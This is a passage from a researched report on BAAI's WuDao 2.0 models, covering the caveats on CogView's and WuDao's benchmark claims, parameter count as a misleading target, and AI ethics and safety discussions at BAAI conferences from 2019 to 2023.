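| 0 (no blur) | 27.1 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 19.4 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 83.5 |
| 8 | 23.6 | 85.0 |

CogView's large lead over DALL-E appears only after the images are blurred. Without blurring, the two were nearly tied, and two older, smaller systems, DM-GAN and DF-GAN, beat both with an FID score of 26.5. The paper's abstract accurately describes the result as a record on "the blurred MS COCO dataset", but BAAI's list of benchmarks dropped that qualification.

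CogView and DALL-E were not compared under identical conditions. DALL-E chose the best of 512 pictures for each caption and CogView the best of 60, which should have favoured DALL-E. But the two systems used different methods to choose, and CogView's method produced better FID scores than DALL-E's. The CogView team also increased the contrast of CogView's pictures by a factor of 1.5. The team had no access to DALL-E, so it read DALL-E's scores off charts OpenAI had published.

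Ding and colleagues suggested several reasons for CogView's lead over DALL-E besides better training. CogView had trained on about 1.7 times as many tokens, and DALL-E had learned from many cartoons and computer-rendered images, which look less like MS COCO's photographs. If the second reason is right, part of the gap reflects the test rather than the general quality of the pictures.

The team tested CogView with human judges on 2,950 groups of pictures but left out DALL-E, so the test doesn't show which of the two people prefer. Judges chose CogView's picture as the best 37% of the time, far more often than pictures from three older systems. They chose real photographs that had passed through the tokenizer 60% of the time. They ranked DM-GAN last despite its excellent unblurred FID, so a good FID score is weak evidence that people will like the pictures.

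CogView was a strong result for a public model a third of DALL-E's size. In the interview transcribed in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)*, Tang called its performance "much better" than DALL-E's and its architecture "totally different", but his team's paper says that DALL-E "independently proposed the same idea" and came out first.

### The missing comparison with GPT-3

In the same interview, Craig Smith asked Tang how meaningful the parameter count was, and whether WuDao was twice or ten times as capable as GPT-3. Tang replied that the team had not compared WuDao with GPT-3 "because we cannot get the API", through which OpenAI sold access to its model. He added that WuDao handled Chinese, English and images, while GPT-3, as far as he knew, handled only English.

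This seems to contradict the SuperGLUE entry on BAAI's list. BAAI probably compared a smaller model with scores that OpenAI had published, so it did not need access to GPT-3. Such a comparison can still mislead, because P-tuning uses the few examples for further training, whereas GPT-3 was given them in its input and its parameters stayed fixed.

OpenAI didn't offer its interface in China, so the team couldn't run its model and OpenAI's side by side. Ding and Xiao quote a BAAI expert who warned in an official video that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade". But the team could still have tested WuDao 1.75T on English benchmarks and compared the scores with OpenAI's published ones, as Tang's group did a year later for GLM-130B.

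Tang himself didn't say WuDao had overtaken OpenAI. He divided the work into three stages. In the first, his team followed GPT-3 and DALL-E. In the second, which was only beginning, they would produce something comparable with OpenAI's work, better in some parts and "probably not so good" in others. In the third, they hoped to build the best models.

### What outsiders could use

Engadget and VentureBeat wrote that BAAI had announced the "release" of WuDao 2.0. This was accurate for the smaller models. Tang said that by January 2022 the team had published more than 20 models based on WuDao, along with interfaces for using them. CogView's code was public, and anyone could try the model on a website by entering a description in Chinese. According to the CogView paper, Alibaba had also put a separate 3-billion-parameter version into use for fashion design, so at least one of the applications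 discussed at the launch was carried out.

Tang said that hosting WuDao 1.75T for the public would be too expensive, so partner companies took copies away on hard disks. By then BAAI had an association of more than 30 large Chinese companies, up from the 22 partners reported at the launch. The team planned to offer a public interface later. Researchers outside this circle could read the FastMoE code and test the smaller models, but had no obvious way to check what the largest one could do.

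Ding and Xiao applied for access to Chinese models as part of research current to January 2023. BAAI's WuDao platform asked users to accept an agreement but didn't screen them. GLM-130B had a stricter process, requiring applicants to describe their background and intended use.

### Parameter count as a target

Some readers suspected early on that the headline parameter count was misleading. In June 2021 a member of the online forum LessWrong quoted Engadget's article and asked how big a deal WuDao was. One commenter had heard that its score on the LAMBADA benchmark was significantly lower than GPT-3's. Another passed on a rumor that the developers were adding parameters in a way that was cheap to train but didn't work that well, and mentioned mixture of experts.

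Both remarks were hearsay, but they were roughly accurate. The makers later confirmed the design, and the GLM model scored about four points below GPT-3 on LAMBADA. However, GLM was a sub-model, and the rumour was unclear about which WuDao model it referred to.

Commenters in the thread also discussed Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people make it their target. One joked that if funding agencies rewarded whoever promised the most parameters, researchers would find ways to supply them. Another thought the amount of computation was harder to fake than the number of parameters. A third preferred to judge models by how well they predict text, but still thought the parameter count gave some indication of the money and engineering skill behind a project.

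Ding and Xiao later compiled figures that support comparing models by computation rather than parameter count. They put the training of M6-10T, the Alibaba model that broke WuDao's record, at 5.5 billion trillion operations. CogView took 26.8 billion trillion, almost five times as many, though it had only one 2,500th as many parameters. GPT-3 took about 315 billion trillion. Ding and Xiao give no figure for WuDao 1.75T.

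### The assessment of 2023

Ding and Xiao concluded that WuDao 2.0 was "overhyped in a few ways". It was a series of models, but press reports had implied that one model could do everything from writing text to folding proteins. Differences in how developers prompted the models made some benchmark comparisons with GPT-3 unreliable. No paper clearly described the model with 1.75 trillion parameters, which made its abilities hard to assess.

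BAAI and the press share responsibility for the first problem, because BAAI gave the model family and its largest model the same name. The third problem is the most serious, because a technical paper could have settled most of the other questions.

Ding and Xiao had a higher opinion of Chinese models in general, and judged that the leading ones were not far behind the best Western models. They cited results on English tests, such as the record Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set on SuperGLUE. But they also used parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance, and one of their examples was BaGuaLu, another mixture-of-experts model.

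## AI ethics and the risks of large models at the conference

Ethics was among the topics of the 2021 conference, but there is little public record of what anyone said about it. The launch text on SegmentFault names 13 of the 29 forums, none of them on ethics or risk, and accounts of the conference identify no chair, speaker or argument from an ethics session. The institute's events before and after 2021, and two of its researchers, Zeng Yi and Tang Jie, provide better evidence of how people at BAAI thought about risk.

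### Before 2021

In 2019, within months of opening, BAAI launched the Beijing AI Principles, a list of 15 short statements on AI ethics. Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* names Peking University, Tsinghua, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the endorsers.

The principles fall into three groups, on research and development, use, and governance. Most deal with problems that ordinary AI products already raised, such as biased results, data security, informed consent and lost jobs. *Beijing's AI Principles*, a blog post from June 2019, also lists "human-AI alignment" as a theme, meaning that AI should conform to human values, including privacy and freedom. The final principle encourages research into the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence and of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds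 human abilities.

The blog post criticised the principles for being short and general, and suggested that little work might have gone into them. The criticism of their general language is fair, because a company could endorse a statement that AI should do good without changing anything it did.

Government officials were less inclined to worry about advanced AI. In a speech reported by the news site Huanqiu, probably given at BAAI's first conference in autumn 2019, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, warned against two opposite mistakes. One was to underrate AI by assuming its current limits would last. The other, which Li called "deification" (神化), was to become afraid of AI by assuming strong AI was about to arrive. Li thought strong AI was still rather distant, but he asked for attention to AI's effects on ethics, law and society.

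The second conference, held online in June 2020, had a forum on ethics, governance and sustainable development. It was one of 19 forums that BAAI (2020) listed ten days before the event. According to Meituan Technology Team's *2020 Beijing Zhiyuan AI Conference*, the programme ended with a session on AI safety, privacy and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its output). Privacy is a concern about existing systems, but "safety" is harder to classify because it can cover anything from systems that fail under attack to systems that escape human control.

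### Zeng Yi

Zeng Yi, who led BAAI's ethics work, studied brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The best record of his thinking near the time of the launch is a set of slides from November 2020, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020), which is on the German Ethics Council's website.

Zeng counted at least 76 sets of AI principles worldwide by the end of October 2020 and sorted the main approaches into schools of thought. These ranged from schools centred on human beings to schools centred on ecology or the cosmos. Some, such as the European Union's "trustworthy AI" and Microsoft's "AI for good", dealt mostly with existing technology. Others grew out of worries about machines more capable than people. These included "friendly AI", from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and "human-compatible AI", from the University of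 California, Berkeley.

The slides add another school, "Harmonious AI", which aims at "optimizing symbiosis" between people and AI. "Symbiosis" suggests a long-term relationship in which AI is more than a tool, but the term leaves open what would happen if the two sides' interests conflicted, which is the main question for people worried about loss of control. Zeng clearly knew the literature on long-term risk, but the slides are poor evidence of how likely or urgent he thought such risks were.

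Yi Zeng's later career shows his interest in AI ethics more clearly. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* describes him as the founding director of the Center for Long-term AI and the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He also joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

### Tang Jie on general AI and pre-trained models

In an Eye on AI interview in January 2022, Tang said he expected machines to beat people at most cognitive tasks within 10 to 20 years. He favoured government action on general AI, but not on pre-trained models like WuDao.

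The distinction makes sense if pre-trained models are useful but limited tools. Rules written for a system that outperforms people at most mental work would be poorly suited to one that completes sentences and draws pictures. The distinction is harder to reconcile with Zhang Hongjiang's claim at the launch that large models were a path to general intelligence. If Zhang was right, there might be no clear point when a pre-trained model became general AI, and a government that waited for one could act too late.

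Pre-trained models also raised problems unrelated to general intelligence. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Fudan University described these in *通用模型的伦理与治理* (2022), a Chinese paper on the ethics and governance of "general-purpose models", their term for large pre-trained models. They looked for the sources of harm in a model's algorithms, data and computing power. They list unreliable and untrue output, bias, toxic language, unfairness, loss of privacy and environmental damage.

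The paper also argues, more philosophically, that people who use such a model deal with the world partly through it, so the relation between human and world becomes one of human, model and world. The model works as a kind of mirror, and its users may not be able to see how it produces the reflection. The researchers wanted ethical safeguards throughout a model's development and use. That is a much earlier point of intervention than Tang's, although safeguards need not be government regulation.

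### The forums of 2022 and 2023

BAAI held an AI ethics and governance forum on 1 June 2022, exactly a year after the WuDao 2.0 launch, with Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) as a co-organiser. Liang Zheng, the institute's vice-dean, moderated. The discussion was mostly about how to turn principles into working rules, according to I-AIIG's *Advancing AI trustworthiness* (2022). Zhao Zhiyun, who headed a research centre at the science ministry, said that organisations around the world had issued more than 100 documents on AI ethics and governance.

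Wendell Wallach, an academic member of I-AIIG, compared regulation in China, the United States and the European Union. He thought China was moving fast and running large-scale experiments that other countries could learn from. He saw advantages and drawbacks in all three approaches and thought none was likely to be enough on its own.

Osamu Sakura of the University of Tokyo and his colleague Haruka Maeda had used a questionnaire to study how Japanese people felt about cases of algorithmic bias. Sakura wanted to use the results to design ethics training for users and designers as well as programmers.

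Two other speakers came closer to discussing control. Chen Xiaoping, a computer scientist at the University of Science and Technology of China, named controllability as one of three main challenges, along with rationality and social impact, and said each needed its own approach. Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, proposed a system for evaluating AI, giving early warning of problems and controlling them. As I-AIIG reports them, neither proposal was specifically about systems more capable than people, since regulators could also want early warning of problems such as a biased lending program.

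Loss of control became much more prominent at the conference of 9 to 11 June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. BAAI now held a forum on AI safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* describes AI risks and ethics as a particular focus of the whole event, and names Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark among the speakers. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had both warned for years that people might lose control of advanced AI. Zeng's slides had already included the schools of thought associated with both men in 2020.
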